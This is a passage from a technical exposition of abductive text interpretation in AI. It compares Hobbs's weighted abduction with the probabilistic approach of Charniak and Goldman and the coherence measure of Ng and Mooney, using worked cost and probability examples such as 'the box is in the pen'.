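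A speaker who says "the compressor" generally expects the hearer to know which one, so a hearer who merely assumes that some compressor exists has probably failed to identify the one the speaker meant. The phrase "a compressor" doesn't require the hearer to identify a known one. Casualty reports mostly omit articles, so the program has to determine which nouns refer to things the reader already knows about. In "Retained oil sample and filter for future analysis", the reader already knows about the filter, but the sample is new.

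Assuming a relation without explaining it carries the highest penalty, because it leaves the problem of interpretation unsolved. The compressor message has three relations to explain. The program must relate the lube oil to the alarm, which sounds when the oil pressure drops too low. It must also relate the alarm, a device, to its sounding, because "after" relates events. Finally, it must find an event for the other side of "after", where the grammar allows either the compressor or the disengaging. The disengaging is already an event, so the program can choose it without penalty, using the rule that everything is related to itself.

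With these costs, assuming the entire message without proof would cost $104. The Boston interpretation would cost $3, for assuming the verb. A newcomer who had never heard of the Boston office could still understand the sentence, but would have to assume the office exists, at a cost of $10, and that it is connected with the city, at some further cost.

### How the cost travels

The program also needs a price for statements that are not in the sentence but would explain something in it. Each condition of a rule therefore carries a weight, shown here in brackets:

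P₁ (w₁) ∧ P₂ (w₂) ⊃ Q

If assuming Q costs *c*, then assuming P₁ costs w₁ × c and assuming P₂ costs w₂ × c. The search runs as follows:

1. Give every statement in the logical form its assumption cost.
2. Prove a statement from known facts where possible, which makes it free.
3. Otherwise assume it at its current cost, or chain backward through a rule and pass the cost on to the rule's conditions.
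4. Merge two statements if they can be the same statement, and keep the lower of their two costs.
5. Reject any set of assumptions that contradicts what is known, and choose the proof whose assumptions cost least in total.

Keeping the lower cost makes sense for a text such as "A dog came in. The dog barked." Assuming the first dog costs $1, and assuming the second costs $10. Once the program treats them as the same dog, the total is the $1 for introducing it, because mentioning it again adds no cost.

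A single word can contain both old and new information. Hobbs and colleagues take an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "John walked into the room. The chandelier shone brightly." The definite phrase "the chandelier" refers to something not yet mentioned. Suppose the theory contains the rules that rooms have lights and that a light with many fixtures is a chandelier. Chaining backward from the chandelier, the program can prove that there is a light because there is a room, so it has to assume only the fixtures. If assuming the chandelier outright costs $10 and each condition of the chandelier rule has a weight of 0.6, assuming the fixtures costs $6.

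Hobbs and colleagues show what merging does to the total with two rules:

- P₁ (0.6) ∧ P₂ (0.6) ⊃ Q₁
- P₂ (0.6) ∧ P₃ (0.6) ⊃ Q₂

The program has to account for Q₁ and Q₂, and assuming them costs $10 each, or $20 in total. It can instead chain backward, which gives P₁ and P₂ from one rule and P₂ and P₃ from the other, at $6 each. These four assumptions would cost $24, but the program merges the two copies of P₂ and counts that cost once. Assuming P₁, P₂ and P₃ therefore costs $18, so the program chooses these three causes over assuming Q₁ and Q₂ directly.

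Decades later, Schüller found no precise formal description of these costs in the literature, so he wrote one. His version keeps every cost that a statement acquires during the proof and counts the lowest. He notes that if rules can loop and the program can invent new individuals without limit, no procedure can always find the lowest-cost explanation.

### Cautious readings and specific ones

When the program has no other evidence, the sum of the weights in a rule with two conditions determines whether it assumes a statement or the causes that would explain it. If the sum is below one, assuming both causes has a lower total cost than assuming the statement, so the program always looks for causes. If the sum is above one, assuming the statement has the lower cost, and the program stops there.

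Earlier abductive programs mostly did diagnosis, which requires specific explanations. A patient with chest pains gains nothing from the diagnosis "chest pains" and wants to hear something like "pneumonia". Hobbs and colleagues call this approach "most specific abduction". Understanding language usually requires less specific assumptions. If a report mentions a fluid, a reader should not conclude that it is lube oil, since the writer may have meant only that it was a fluid. Stickel calls this cautious policy "least specific abduction" and proposes it as the better one for language.

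Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between informativeness and correctness. A more specific assumption makes the interpretation more informative but less likely to be correct. In "Alarm sounded. Flow obstructed", a reader who knows that the alarm monitors lube oil pressure has good reason to think that the flow of lube oil was obstructed. The program should make that more specific assumption when the text supports it.

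Weights that are each below one but add up to more than one give roughly this behaviour. The weights of 0.6 above add up to 1.2, so when only Q₁ needs explaining, the two causes cost $12 and the program assumes Q₁ for $10 instead. If the text has already established P₁, the remaining cause costs only $6, so the program assumes that cause. If Q₁ and Q₂ share a cause, merging can make it cheaper to assume the causes than to assume Q₁ and Q₂, as in the $18 case.

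The same holds for the lawn if we give the rule "if it rained, the lawn is wet" a weight of 1.2. If the program is told only that the lawn is wet, it assumes that fact for $10, because assuming rain would cost $12. If it is also told that the street is wet, it infers rain, because assuming the two facts separately would cost $20 and assuming rain explains both for $12.

The number of statements needed before the program infers their causes depends heavily on the exact weights. Suppose each of *n* statements costs *c* to assume and has one cause of its own and one shared by all, and every condition has weight *w*. Assuming the statements themselves costs *nc* and assuming the causes costs (n + 1)*wc*, so the program infers the causes when w < n/(n + 1). With weights of 0.6, two statements are enough. At 0.7, the three causes in the worked case would cost $21, and the program would not infer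 them. At 0.8, it would need five statements. Nothing in the text or the world distinguishes these cases, so a small error in a weight can change the interpretation.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest setting the weights in a rule according to how much each condition contributes to the meaning of the conclusion. For "a car with no top is a convertible", they give "car" 0.8 and "no top" 0.4. To show why "car" gets more weight, they ask the reader to imagine two doors, one with a car behind it and the other with something that has no top. Anyone hoping to win a convertible would choose the door with the car. In the program, knowing that something is a car lowers the cost of assuming it is a convertible from $10 to $4, while knowing only that it has no top lowers the cost to $8.

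### "Et cetera" conditions

Backward chaining can use a rule only from its conclusion to its conditions, and much of what people know seems to take the form of rules that run in the wrong direction. In the text "Flow obstructed. Metal particles in lube oil filter," the first sentence implies a fluid, which a reader will want to identify with the lube oil in the second. To do this, the program has to prove lube-oil(x), where x is the fluid. It has a rule that lube oil is a fluid, but that rule can only prove that something is a fluid, not that it is lube oil. The reverse rule, that every fluid is lube oil, would allow the proof but is false.

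Hobbs and colleagues repair the reverse rule with an extra condition:

fluid(x) ∧ etc₁(x) ≡ lube-oil(x)

The predicate etc₁ stands for whatever else a fluid needs in order to be lube oil, which nobody has to spell out. The program can never prove etc₁, but it can assume it for a penalty. When the program chains backward from the lube oil, it now finds the fluid from the first sentence and incurs a penalty only for assuming etc₁. The formula still yields the original fact that lube oil is a fluid when read from right to left.

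The result is a two-way rule, as in the completion of a theory, but without completion's risky claim that the listed causes are the only ones. An et cetera condition makes hardly any claim about the world. Given that lube oil is a fluid, some property must separate it from other fluids, and etc₁ names that property. The condition's practical effect comes entirely from its weight. For elephants, Hobbs and colleagues give "mammal" a weight of only 0.2 and put most of the weight on the et cetera condition. Learning that something is a mammal therefore gives only slight support for assuming that it is an elephant.

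Et cetera conditions also handle rules with exceptions. Hobbs writes "birds fly" as bird(x) ∧ etc₂(x) ⊃ fly(x) and sets a lower penalty for assuming etc₂ the more reliable the rule is. The program can assume etc₂ for an ordinary bird but not for a penguin, where doing so would lead to a contradiction. Hobbs observes that etc₂ is the negation of McCarthy's abnormality predicate. The penalties rank exceptions, which circumscription in its basic form does not do.

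With et cetera conditions available, definitions can do a lot of work. One of the harder examples in the 1988 paper is "The plain was reduced by erosion to its present level." The sentence leaves open what eroded and what "its" refers to. Hobbs and colleagues supply these definitions, each with an et cetera condition:

- To reduce something is to make it decrease on a vertical scale.
- Erosion is a landform's decrease in altitude, and altitude is a vertical scale.
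- A plain is a flat landform.
- A level is the position of something flat on a vertical scale.

Chaining backward from "reduced" and from "erosion" yields a decrease in each case. Merging the two decreases makes the thing that eroded the same as the thing that was reduced, namely the plain. "Plain" and "erosion" each yield a landform, which supports the same identification. "Plain" and "level" each yield something flat, and merging those makes "its" refer to the plain. The words in the sentence carry overlapping information, and the proof that assumes the least uses this overlap.

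### How merging chooses between meanings

Hobbs borrows an example from Graeme Hirst, "The plane taxied to the terminal", in which three words are ambiguous. A plane can be an aircraft or a tool for smoothing wood. "Taxied" can describe an aircraft moving along the ground or a person riding in a cab. A terminal can belong to an airport or a computer. Hobbs's theory has a rule for each of these meanings, and another rule that an airport has airplanes and a terminal.

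Hobbs describes the outcome without giving numbers, but the prices above can supply some. Let "the plane" and "the terminal" cost $10 each and "taxied" cost $3, and let the weights in every rule add up to 1.2.

- Taking the three words on trust, without choosing a meaning, costs $23.
- A wood smoother, a cab ride and a computer terminal cost $12, $3.60 and $12, or $27.60 in total.
- Chaining back from "plane" to an aircraft and then to an airport gives a price of 10 × 1.2 × 1.2 = $14.40 for the airport. "Terminal" leads to an airport at the same price. Merging the two airports leaves $14.40, and the movement along the ground adds at most $3.60, for a total of no more than $18.

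The airport reading costs the least, but only because the program merges two assumed airports into one. If it had to assume two separate airports, that reading would cost $32.40, more than either of the others. The woodworking reading has a further problem that Hobbs doesn't count. The plane is what taxies in the sentence, so the wood smoother would have to be a person or stand for one.

Merging can also connect one sentence to the next. Schüller's main example is "Mary lost her father. She is depressed." Under his rules, a person can be depressed because they are a pessimist or because someone important has died. The rules also allow losing a person to mean that the person has died. Assuming that the father is dead therefore helps to explain both the loss and the depression, while assuming that Mary is a pessimist would explain only the depression. The proof also merges two statements that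 someone is female, one derived from the name Mary and the other from "she", and so treats Mary and "she" as the same person.

Hobbs also requires the program to prove some relation between the situations that adjacent sentences describe. He applies this to "The police prohibited the women from demonstrating. They feared violence", adapted from a famous pair of sentences by Terry Winograd. To show that the fear explains the prohibition, the program needs a causal chain between them. It has rules that people don't want what they fear, that demonstrations cause violence, that people who don't want an effect don't want its cause, and that those in authority prohibit what they don't want. The police are in authority, so these rules complete the chain if "they" means the police. If "because they advocated violence" replaces the second sentence, the program uses different rules to conclude that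 "they" means the women.

Grammar can go into the same proof. Hobbs and colleagues write a small grammar as rules. Under one rule, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase makes a sentence, provided that the two make sense together. To prove that a string of words is a sentence, the program therefore has to interpret it. Weights on the grammar rules allow the program to handle damaged input. If the verb phrase carries more weight than the noun phrase, the program accepts a message that lacks a subject more readily than one that lacks a verb, which suits casualty reports.

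### Absurd assumptions and absurd mergers

The SRI group first tried the method on the sentence "There was adequate lube oil." Appelt and Hobbs report in *Making Abduction More Efficient* that the program found the right interpretation, in which the oil was the air compressor's lube oil and its adequacy was the new information. The program also found a wrong interpretation. Because the theory included a statement that the lube oil *pressure* was adequate, the program merged the two adequacies and then assumed that the pressure was lube oil.

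The consistency check should have ruled out the assumption that the pressure was lube oil, and would have if the theory had stated that a pressure is not a material. But a full check can take a very long time or never finish, so the group replaced it with a table of types that lists which kinds of thing each predicate applies to and which kinds don't overlap. Appelt and Hobbs treat the table as a set of guesses about what people would think to say. They note that it would wrongly exclude their own report of the error, "It then assumed that the pressure was lube oil."

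Merging also needs limits. The logical form of "ships and planes" states twice that something is plural. A program that merges whatever it can will merge those two statements and conclude that the ships are the planes. A shared property is evidence of identity only if it is fairly specific, and being plural is true of too many things. Appelt and Hobbs therefore exempt very general predicates from merging. They also bar the program from assuming certain statements at all, such as that some unknown ship is the *Enterprise*, because the program could prove that if it were true. This brings back part of the list of abducible statements that weighted abduction had replaced.

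### Axioms and numbers set by hand

Hobbs admits that his examples work so well because he "cavalierly assumed the most convenient axioms", and he calls building a knowledge base before seeing the texts a serious research problem. The police example relies on the rule that demonstrations cause violence. This is hardly common knowledge, and most demonstrations are peaceful, but without the rule the program would have to assume both the violence and its connection with demonstrating. A knowledge base written before seeing the sentence might well lack this rule, or contain ten others that lead to different interpretations.

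True axioms can cause problems too. Appelt and Hobbs wanted their program to conclude that bombs in Catalonia had gone off in Spain, so they added the rule that whatever is in a place is also in any larger place containing it. The rule is much like the one in McCarthy's airport example. The program became extraordinarily slow because it kept applying the rule to its own results, so they replaced the rule with several that stop after three steps. They had to change the form of the knowledge to suit the program, which the logicists had hoped to prevent by writing the knowledge down first.

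The weights and assumption costs had no firmer basis than the axioms. Hobbs and colleagues thought that the weights should in principle depend on probabilities, such as how often a thing with no top turns out to be a convertible in the texts at hand. In practice they set the weights by "a rough, intuitive sense of semantic contribution" and then adjusted them on sample texts. They expected to find the assumption costs by experiment too, and in 1988 they were still working out what the numbers meant. There is some doubt about how much the worked examples can prove, because an author can adjust both the axioms and the weights to get the right interpretation of almost any single sentence. The real test is whether one set of axioms and weights can handle many sentences that the author has not seen.

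In *Deep Natural Language Understanding of News Text*, Shree, Liu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that most language researchers turned to statistical methods, but they report steady advances in the theory and software of interpretation as abduction. Weighted abduction is also used outside language. Motoura, Hoshino and colleagues (2025), in *A Logical Formalisation of a Hypothesis in Weighted Abduction*, describe systems for cybersecurity and for running industrial plants. In the plant example, the "observation" is a goal, such as a high flow of water in a pipe. The program's explanation, that someone opened the faucet, serves as the instruction.

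Setting the weights is still a problem for these systems. Motoura and colleagues at NEC note that weights chosen in advance for an application do not suit every case, so the hypothesis that scores best may not seem the most plausible to the user. They propose leaving the weights unchanged and having the user mark features of the program's hypotheses as right, wrong or neutral, after which the program searches again for hypotheses that fit. They prove that under certain conditions this exchange always ends, and that in its fuller version it reaches hypotheses with the features shared by all those the user intended.

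## Choosing among rival explanations

Weighted abduction ranks interpretations by the total cost of their assumptions, and Hobbs and colleagues set those costs largely by intuition. Around 1990, two other groups proposed different ways to rank explanations of a text. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, at Brown University, used probability. Hwee Tou Ng and Raymond Mooney, at the University of Texas at Austin, used coherence, meaning how well an explanation ties the parts of a text together. The measures agree on many texts but can disagree even on a text of two short sentences.

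### The most probable explanation

Charniak and Goldman began with a system much like Hobbs's. They came to worry that the numbers in its rules had no theoretical basis, and switched to probabilities, according to Norvig and Wilensky's *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation* (1990). Goldman and Charniak's *A Probabilistic Approach to Text Understanding* (1990) describes understanding a text as reasoning from effects to causes, and uses probability theory to handle the uncertainty in syntax, meaning and context.

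The rule for reasoning from effects to causes is Bayes' rule:

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(O | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(O) is the same for every hypothesis, so a program can rank them without computing it.

Suppose that on a summer night the chance of rain is 0.1 and the chance that someone leaves the sprinkler on is 0.01. In the morning, the lawn is wet and the street is dry. The sprinkler would produce this combination with probability 0.9. Rain would produce it with probability 0.05, because the street would have to dry before anyone looked.

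| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Cost (−ln of product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 4.71 |
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5.30 |

The sprinkler is the more probable explanation, although rain is ten times as common. If these are the only candidates and they never occur together, the sprinkler has a probability of 0.009/0.014, or 64%, and rain has a probability of 36%. In the purely logical version of this example, the dry street contradicted rain and ruled it out.

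The last column converts probability into cost. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the sprinkler's cost is 4.61 for its prior plus 0.11 for its likelihood, or 4.71 when added before rounding. The most probable hypothesis always has the lowest cost. Charniak and Shimony (1990), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, extended this to whole proofs. They defined a proof's cost as the sum of the costs of its assumptions and the rules it uses, and proved that finding the lowest-cost proof is equivalent to finding the most probable state of a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes.

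Shimony and Charniak, in *A New Algorithm for Finding MAP Assignments to Belief Networks*, a paper from the same period, set out the steps of such a proof:

1. A complete story gives every variable in the network a value. Its probability is the product of one table entry per variable.
2. Let each entry cost the negative logarithm of its probability. The total cost of a story is then the negative logarithm of the story's probability.
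3. Consider only stories that agree with the evidence. Dividing their probabilities by P(O) doesn't change their order.
4. The cheapest of these stories is therefore the most probable one given the evidence. Statisticians call it the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, assignment.

This means a difference in cost can be converted into odds, which is not possible with costs in dollars. The sprinkler explanation has a cost 0.59 lower than the rain explanation, and 0.59 is the natural logarithm of 1.8, so the odds are 1.8 to 1 in favour of the sprinkler.

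However, the most probable complete story need not contain the most probable answer to a particular question. Suppose the sprinkler has a probability of 0.4 and rain 0.6, but the theory splits rain into drizzle and downpour, at 0.3 each. The most probable single story is then the sprinkler, even though it probably rained. Adding a distinction that is irrelevant to the question can therefore change which story is chosen.

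### What the dollar costs mean, and whether a program can learn them

In 1988, Hobbs and colleagues said that assumption costs are measured on the same scale as everything else that makes an interpretation good, which they thought would probably include the length of the proof and the salience of its rules. Charniak and Shimony's result suggests reading each cost as the negative logarithm of a probability. *Abduction for Discourse Interpretation* (Ovchinnikova, Gordon and Hobbs, 2013) shows that this reading fails, because the way weighted abduction passes costs through its rules has no probabilistic interpretation.

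Their example is a wet lawn and a wet street. Suppose rain is the only cause in the theory, and is the right explanation of both on 30% of occasions. The wet lawn then goes unexplained 70% of the time, and so does the wet street. If costs were logarithms of probabilities, adding the costs of assuming the two facts would mean multiplying 0.7 by 0.7, giving 0.49. But the two facts go unexplained on the same occasions, so the correct probability is 0.7. A programmer could choose two costs with the right sum, but the weights would still be a problem. If the theory also included a sprinkler, the cost of explaining both facts by rain would have to reflect the chance that the sprinkler was not involved. Each rule would need different weights for every combination of other rules that might apply, but weighted abduction provides only one weight per condition.

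Ovchinnikova and colleagues nevertheless think that weighted abduction suits language better than its rivals do. One of their examples, taken from earlier work by James Blythe and others, is the pair "The smart man is tall" and "The tall man is smart", which have the same logical form. Suppose the hearer knows that educated people are smart, that big people are tall, that John is educated and that Bill is big. On hearing "The smart man is tall", the hearer should identify the man as John and learn that he is tall. Weighted abduction gets this right if the penalty for assuming "smart" is high and the penalty for assuming "tall" is low. Reversing the penalties picks out Bill for the other sentence. The probabilities of facts about John and Bill can't distinguish the sentences, because both state the same facts.

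To keep this behaviour while using real probabilities, they propose a Bayesian network in which the probability that a rule applies also depends on whether the speaker treats the rule's conclusion as already known and on how many mergers the rule makes possible. In 2013 they had not yet built it.

The more practical response is to tune the numbers on examples, whatever they mean. Naoya Inoue, Kentaro Inui and colleagues expressed the search for the lowest-cost interpretation as an optimisation problem with linear constraints, then had a program learn the costs and weights. The program also learned a cost for merging, which has no cost in the original scheme. Without that cost, a program without the information that John and Bill are different people will interpret "John runs and Bill runs" as describing a single runner.

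Ovchinnikova and colleagues report two remaining problems with learning. Someone still has to choose the starting values, and nobody can interpret the learned values, so nobody can predict which hypothesis the program will prefer. They also point out that there is no collection of correct proofs to test any of these measures against. That seems the more serious obstacle, because a program that learns from right and wrong final answers, such as who "they" refers to, may reach the right answer through an absurd proof.

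Another approach, by Rohit Kate and Raymond Mooney, starts from deduction. It uses Markov logic, which gives each rule a weight and treats a situation that breaks the rule as less probable rather than impossible. Markov logic normally reasons from causes to effects. To make it reason from effects to causes, they added the reverse of every rule and made the alternative causes exclude one another. This is much like completion, except that breaking an added rule only makes a situation less probable, so there is no outright contradiction when the true cause is missing from the list.

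### "The box is in the pen"

Norvig and Wilensky tested the SRI scheme on an old example, "The box is in the pen". A pen is usually a writing implement, sometimes a fenced enclosure and very rarely a female swan. They wrote the rules themselves, since Hobbs and colleagues had not discussed ambiguous words. Under their rules:

- "The box" and "the pen" each cost $10 to assume, and "in" costs $3.
- A writing implement is a pen, with a weight of 0.9.
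- A fenced enclosure is a pen. "Enclosure", "fenced" and an et cetera condition have weights of 0.3 each.
- One thing is in another if the other is an enclosure (0.3) and the first is inside it (0.6).

Assuming the whole sentence without choosing a meaning for "pen" costs $23. Reading "pen" as a writing implement reduces this to $22. For the enclosure reading, the program chains backward from "pen" to an enclosure, a fence and an et cetera condition at $3 each, and from "in" to an enclosure and the box's being inside it, which costs $1.80. It then merges the two enclosures. Norvig and Wilensky count the merged enclosure at $3, which brings the total to $20.80.

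Hobbs and colleagues made a small mistake here. Their merging rule keeps the smaller of the two costs, and the enclosure from "in" costs only 0.3 × $3, or $0.90, so the correct total is $18.70. The program chooses the enclosure reading either way, but the correction increases that reading's advantage over leaving "pen" ambiguous from $2.20 to $4.30.

"The pen is in the box" is harder. The box now supplies the enclosure, so the sentence no longer supports reading "pen" as a fenced enclosure, and Norvig and Wilensky calculate that all three meanings of "pen" cost $20.80. To break the tie, they raise the weights on the fenced enclosure from 0.3 to 0.31, which makes the writing implement slightly cheaper. This works, but the weights, which were supposed to measure the cost of an assumption, now also reflect how often people use a word in a certain sense.

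Norvig and Wilensky think a single number shouldn't measure both how risky an assumption is and how good an explanation it provides. They would use a separate number for each. In "lube-oil alarm", assuming an unexplained relation between the oil and the alarm costs $20. The assumption carries hardly any risk, since putting the two nouns together is strong evidence that some relation exists. Its cost is high because it explains so little. How much the quality of the explanation matters depends on the task. A mechanic diagnosing a compressor needs to know that the alarm sounds when oil pressure drops, but someone fetching a box of lube-oil alarms from a warehouse doesn't.

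They also give the example of a magician who pulls a rabbit out of a hat. They consider "it appeared by magic" a perfect explanation of the event but far too hard to accept as an assumption, while "sleight of hand" is easy to accept but vague. The vague explanation is enough for most of the audience, though not for a rival who wants to copy the trick. Magic seems to explain less than they claim, because it only names a power to produce the rabbit, much as "dormitive power" only names opium's power to cause sleep, so the alarm is the better example.

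The best reply is that a program can store risk and explanatory value separately but must eventually combine them to choose an explanation. The same theory can then cover the warehouse and the compressor, with the two numbers weighted differently in each case. Norvig and Wilensky would probably accept much of this, since they say a common scale for all kinds of evidence is vital to abduction.

### When the cheapest interpretation is still a bad one

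A program that always chooses the lowest-cost interpretation can't report that it doesn't understand. Norvig and Wilensky point out that the difference between failing to interpret "pen" and interpreting it correctly is less than 10% of the total cost. (With the corrected figure of $18.70, it is about 19%.) Changing the weights could widen the gap, but understanding and not understanding would still differ only in cost. Norvig and Wilensky add that a reader may leave an event unexplained because its cause is uncertain, because it is too ordinary to need explaining, or because it is unbelievable. A program that assumes the event at its assigned cost can't distinguish between these reasons.

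One suggested partial remedy for ambiguous words is to keep the sum of the weights below one in each rule for a word's meaning, so that the program always chooses a meaning. The word "duck" in "He saw her duck" needs such rules because a reader must decide between a bird and a movement to understand the sentence. The word "he" needs weights that add up to more than one because the sentence makes sense without deciding whether "he" is a man or a boy.

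Choosing the lowest-cost explanation can also be dangerous when the costs are close. Norvig and Wilensky imagine a driver approaching a junction where a police officer says "don't – stop", which might mean "Don't stop" or "Don't. Stop." A program that minimises cost will choose one reading however small the difference, while a sensible driver would try to find out more.

A better reply is possible here with probabilities than with dollars. Suppose "Don't stop" has a probability of 60%, stopping by mistake does 1 unit of harm, and driving on by mistake does 100. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for stopping and 0.4 × 100 = 40 for driving on, so the driver should stop, even though "Don't stop" is the more probable interpretation. Norvig and Wilensky recommend a similar approach using influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with decisions and their consequences added. A program could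 also give no answer when even its best explanation makes the observation very improbable, which is close to Lipton's requirement that the best explanation be good enough.

A bad interpretation can also win when a deeper one would reveal a contradiction. Norvig and Wilensky's example is "Mary said she had killed herself". The program can assume the saying and the killing at $3 each. Their rules also allow it to chain backward from the saying to Mary being alive and from the killing to her being dead, and to assume these instead, along with two et cetera conditions. These four assumptions also cost $6 in total, and any penalty for the contradiction makes them more expensive. The program therefore chooses the shallow interpretation without detecting that anything is wrong.

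The formal definition of abduction already requires T ∪ H to be consistent, so in one sense the program has just skipped a step. If the rules ran in both directions, as Hobbs and colleagues' et cetera rules do, "Mary is alive" and "Mary is dead" would follow from the shallow interpretation, and a full consistency check would reject it. But a full check may never finish. Norvig and Wilensky propose drawing the obvious conclusions from a sentence before trying to explain it, and requiring the program to explain those too. The program that Ng and Mooney built, ACCEL, does something comparable. It looks for a contradiction but stops at a fixed depth. Either method would catch Mary, whose contradiction is only one step away. (Mary may of course be lying, which the program can't consider because it assumes that the text is true.)

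### Two reasons at once

"John was wondering about lunch when it started to rain. He ran into a restaurant." Most readers will think John went in because of both hunger and rain. As Norvig and Wilensky understand Hobbs's method, it treats explanations as exclusive alternatives, so it has to choose one. The minimality condition has the same effect, since hunger alone would explain the running.

Weighted abduction can find the joint explanation if T has a rule for it. Suppose that assuming John's run into the restaurant costs $3. One rule explains the run by hunger and an et cetera condition, each with a weight of 0.6, and a similar rule explains it by rain. The text has already supplied both hunger and rain, so either explanation costs only the $1.80 for its et cetera condition. If T also has a rule that combines hunger, rain and an et cetera condition, each with a weight of 0.4, the joint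 explanation costs $1.20 and wins. But someone has to think of the combination in advance.

Charniak and Goldman's networks allow two causes to be true together. Norvig and Wilensky reply that two explanations can each be probable without their combination being probable, and a small calculation supports them. The common "noisy-OR" shortcut treats causes as separate triggers. If hunger alone would send John in 30% of the time and rain alone 20%, then with both he goes in 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, of the time. Given that he went in, the chance that both triggers worked is 0.06/0.44, or only 14%. The noisy-OR suits a machine that either of two faults could stop, but motives can add up. A network can represent that with a table entry above 44% for "hungry and raining", but someone must again anticipate the combination.

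No program should combine every pair of explanations it finds. In "Mary was herding water fowl while dodging hostile gunfire. John saw her duck," the context supports both meanings of "duck", but what John saw cannot be both a bird and a movement. Charniak and Goldman handle this by making word meanings mutually exclusive while allowing causes to occur together. Kate and Mooney instead make causes mutually exclusive, which would force the program to choose between hunger and rain.

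### How often things happen, and how stories go

One objection to choosing explanations by probability comes from a two-sentence story: "Jack got a rope. He killed himself." Readers infer that Jack hanged himself with the rope, but Charniak and Goldman's network gave hanging a probability of only about 0.3. Norvig and Wilensky think this is too low for a story, though it would be about right for a report that Jack got a rope and that, soon afterwards and nearby, a man was found to have killed himself.

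Charniak and Goldman introduced a number, E, for the probability that two arbitrary things are the same, and set it higher for stories than for real life. A higher E makes it more likely that the rope Jack got is the rope he used. But E doesn't capture what holds a story together. If John and Mary each pick a whole number from one to ten, the chance that they pick the same number is 0.1, whether in a story or in real life.

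Norvig and Wilensky also tried a longer version, in which Jack wants to tie a mattress to the top of his car, feels like killing himself, and gets some rope. They guess that someone with a mattress to tie down gets a rope with probability 0.5, and that someone who feels suicidal gets one to hang himself with probability 0.001. By those figures, the mattress is by far the more likely explanation. But most of the people they asked found the text confusing and could not choose between the two explanations. This suggests that readers sometimes disregard large differences in frequency, though the evidence is weak because Norvig and Wilensky don't say how many people they asked.

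Ng and Mooney (1990), in *On the Role of Coherence in Abductive Explanation*, make the same point with "John got a gun. He entered the grocery store." It may well be more probable that John got the gun to hunt and went to the store to shop, but readers infer a robbery because it connects the two sentences. Kautz's plan recogniser produced a similar result for a man with a gun at a bank, using the assumption that people carry out as few plans as possible. Ng and Mooney instead attribute the preference to readers' expectation that sentences a writer puts next to each other are related.

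### Measuring coherence

Ng and Mooney measure how well an explanation connects the observations in a text:

C = (sum of N<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of observations) / (N × l(l − 1)/2)

*l* is the number of observations, and *N* is the number of statements in the whole proof. N<sub>ij</sub> is the number of statements that support both observation *i* and observation *j*, counting an observation as support for itself. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

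Their main example is "John was happy. The exam was easy." According to their rules, optimists are happy, people who succeed at something are happy, and someone who studies for an easy exam and takes it succeeds. Explaining John's happiness by optimism requires one assumption, while explaining it by the exam requires two, that he studied and that he took the exam. Optimism is therefore the better explanation under a measure that counts assumptions.

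Coherence reverses the choice and favors the exam explanation. The text provides four observations, which form six pairs: someone is called John, he is happy, there is an exam, and it is easy. The exam explanation adds three statements, that John studied, took the exam and succeeded, which brings the total number of statements, *N*, to 7. "There is an exam" supports both itself and John's happiness, so it connects that pair. "It is easy" also supports both itself and his happiness, which connects a second pair. No statement connects any of the other four pairs, so the score is 2/(7 × 6), or 0.048. The optimism explanation connects none of the pairs and scores 0.

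The score also depends less than a count of assumptions does on how the rules are written. Suppose that taking an easy exam is enough for success, without studying, and that optimists must also be wealthy to be happy. The exam explanation now requires one assumption and the optimism explanation requires two, so the exam explanation has become the simpler one. It is still the more coherent one, scoring 2/(6 × 6), or 0.056, while optimism still scores 0.

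Ng and Mooney also use coherence to decide when to stop explaining. In "John went to the supermarket. He put on the uniform," the best explanation is that John works there, although the text never mentions work. A program that assumes only what the text states can't find this explanation. A program that always looks for deeper causes finds it, but goes on to explain the supermarket by assuming that someone is shopping there. That step adds two statements to the proof and connects no new observations, so it lowers the coherence score from 0.0537 to 0.0474, and ACCEL stops before taking it. Ng and Mooney say their method needs no hand-set weights, which they think let a programmer get any desired explanation. But they had tested it on only half a dozen texts, and had written the rules for those texts themselves.

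Norvig and Wilensky found that a program can sometimes raise its score on this measure just by adding further causes. If a statement connects two observations, anything that explains that statement connects them too. Suppose the program explains the exam by assuming that it was the end of term. The proof now has eight statements, and the end of term supports both the exam and John's happiness. The score rises from 2/42 to 3/48, or from 0.048 to 0.063. Explaining the end of term raises it again, and so does every further cause, however improbable. The score can never exceed 1/6 this way.

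Ng and Mooney's score rises with a longer chain only if the chain explains a statement that already connects observations, which the supermarket did not. But many useful explanations contain such a statement, so the objection stands. A penalty for each assumption would limit the chain, because at some point another cause would lower the score more than its connections raised it. Both sides want something like this. Norvig and Wilensky say that coherence needs to be combined with some notion of cost or probability, and Ng and Mooney name combining coherence with likelihood as future work.

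Two more of Norvig and Wilensky's examples show how hard it is to find the right combination. "John was 22 years old. He lives in California" is a good opening for a story, but a program that searches for connections might infer that John moved there because he thought California was a good place for 22-year-olds. But readers do infer a very improbable connection in "John was happy. The winning lottery number was 174625," which is that John had the winning number. A program that relies on frequency would give this explanation odds of perhaps one in a million and search for another reason for his happiness.

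Norvig and Wilensky still conclude that "abduction is a good model for language interpretation". They object that these programs explain the events in a text but ignore the person who chose to mention them. Charniak and Goldman had suggested, but did not develop, the idea that a program should also consider the probability that a speaker would mention a thing.

This remedy keeps Bayes' rule but changes the observation. The network gives a probability of 0.3 that Jack hanged himself with the rope. If a writer is ten times as likely to mention the rope when Jack hanged himself with it as when he did not, the odds rise from 0.3 : 0.7 to 3 : 0.7, which makes the probability of hanging 81%. The calculation changes only the assumption about why the writer mentioned the rope and keeps the same assumptions about ropes and suicide.

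## Explaining why the speaker said it

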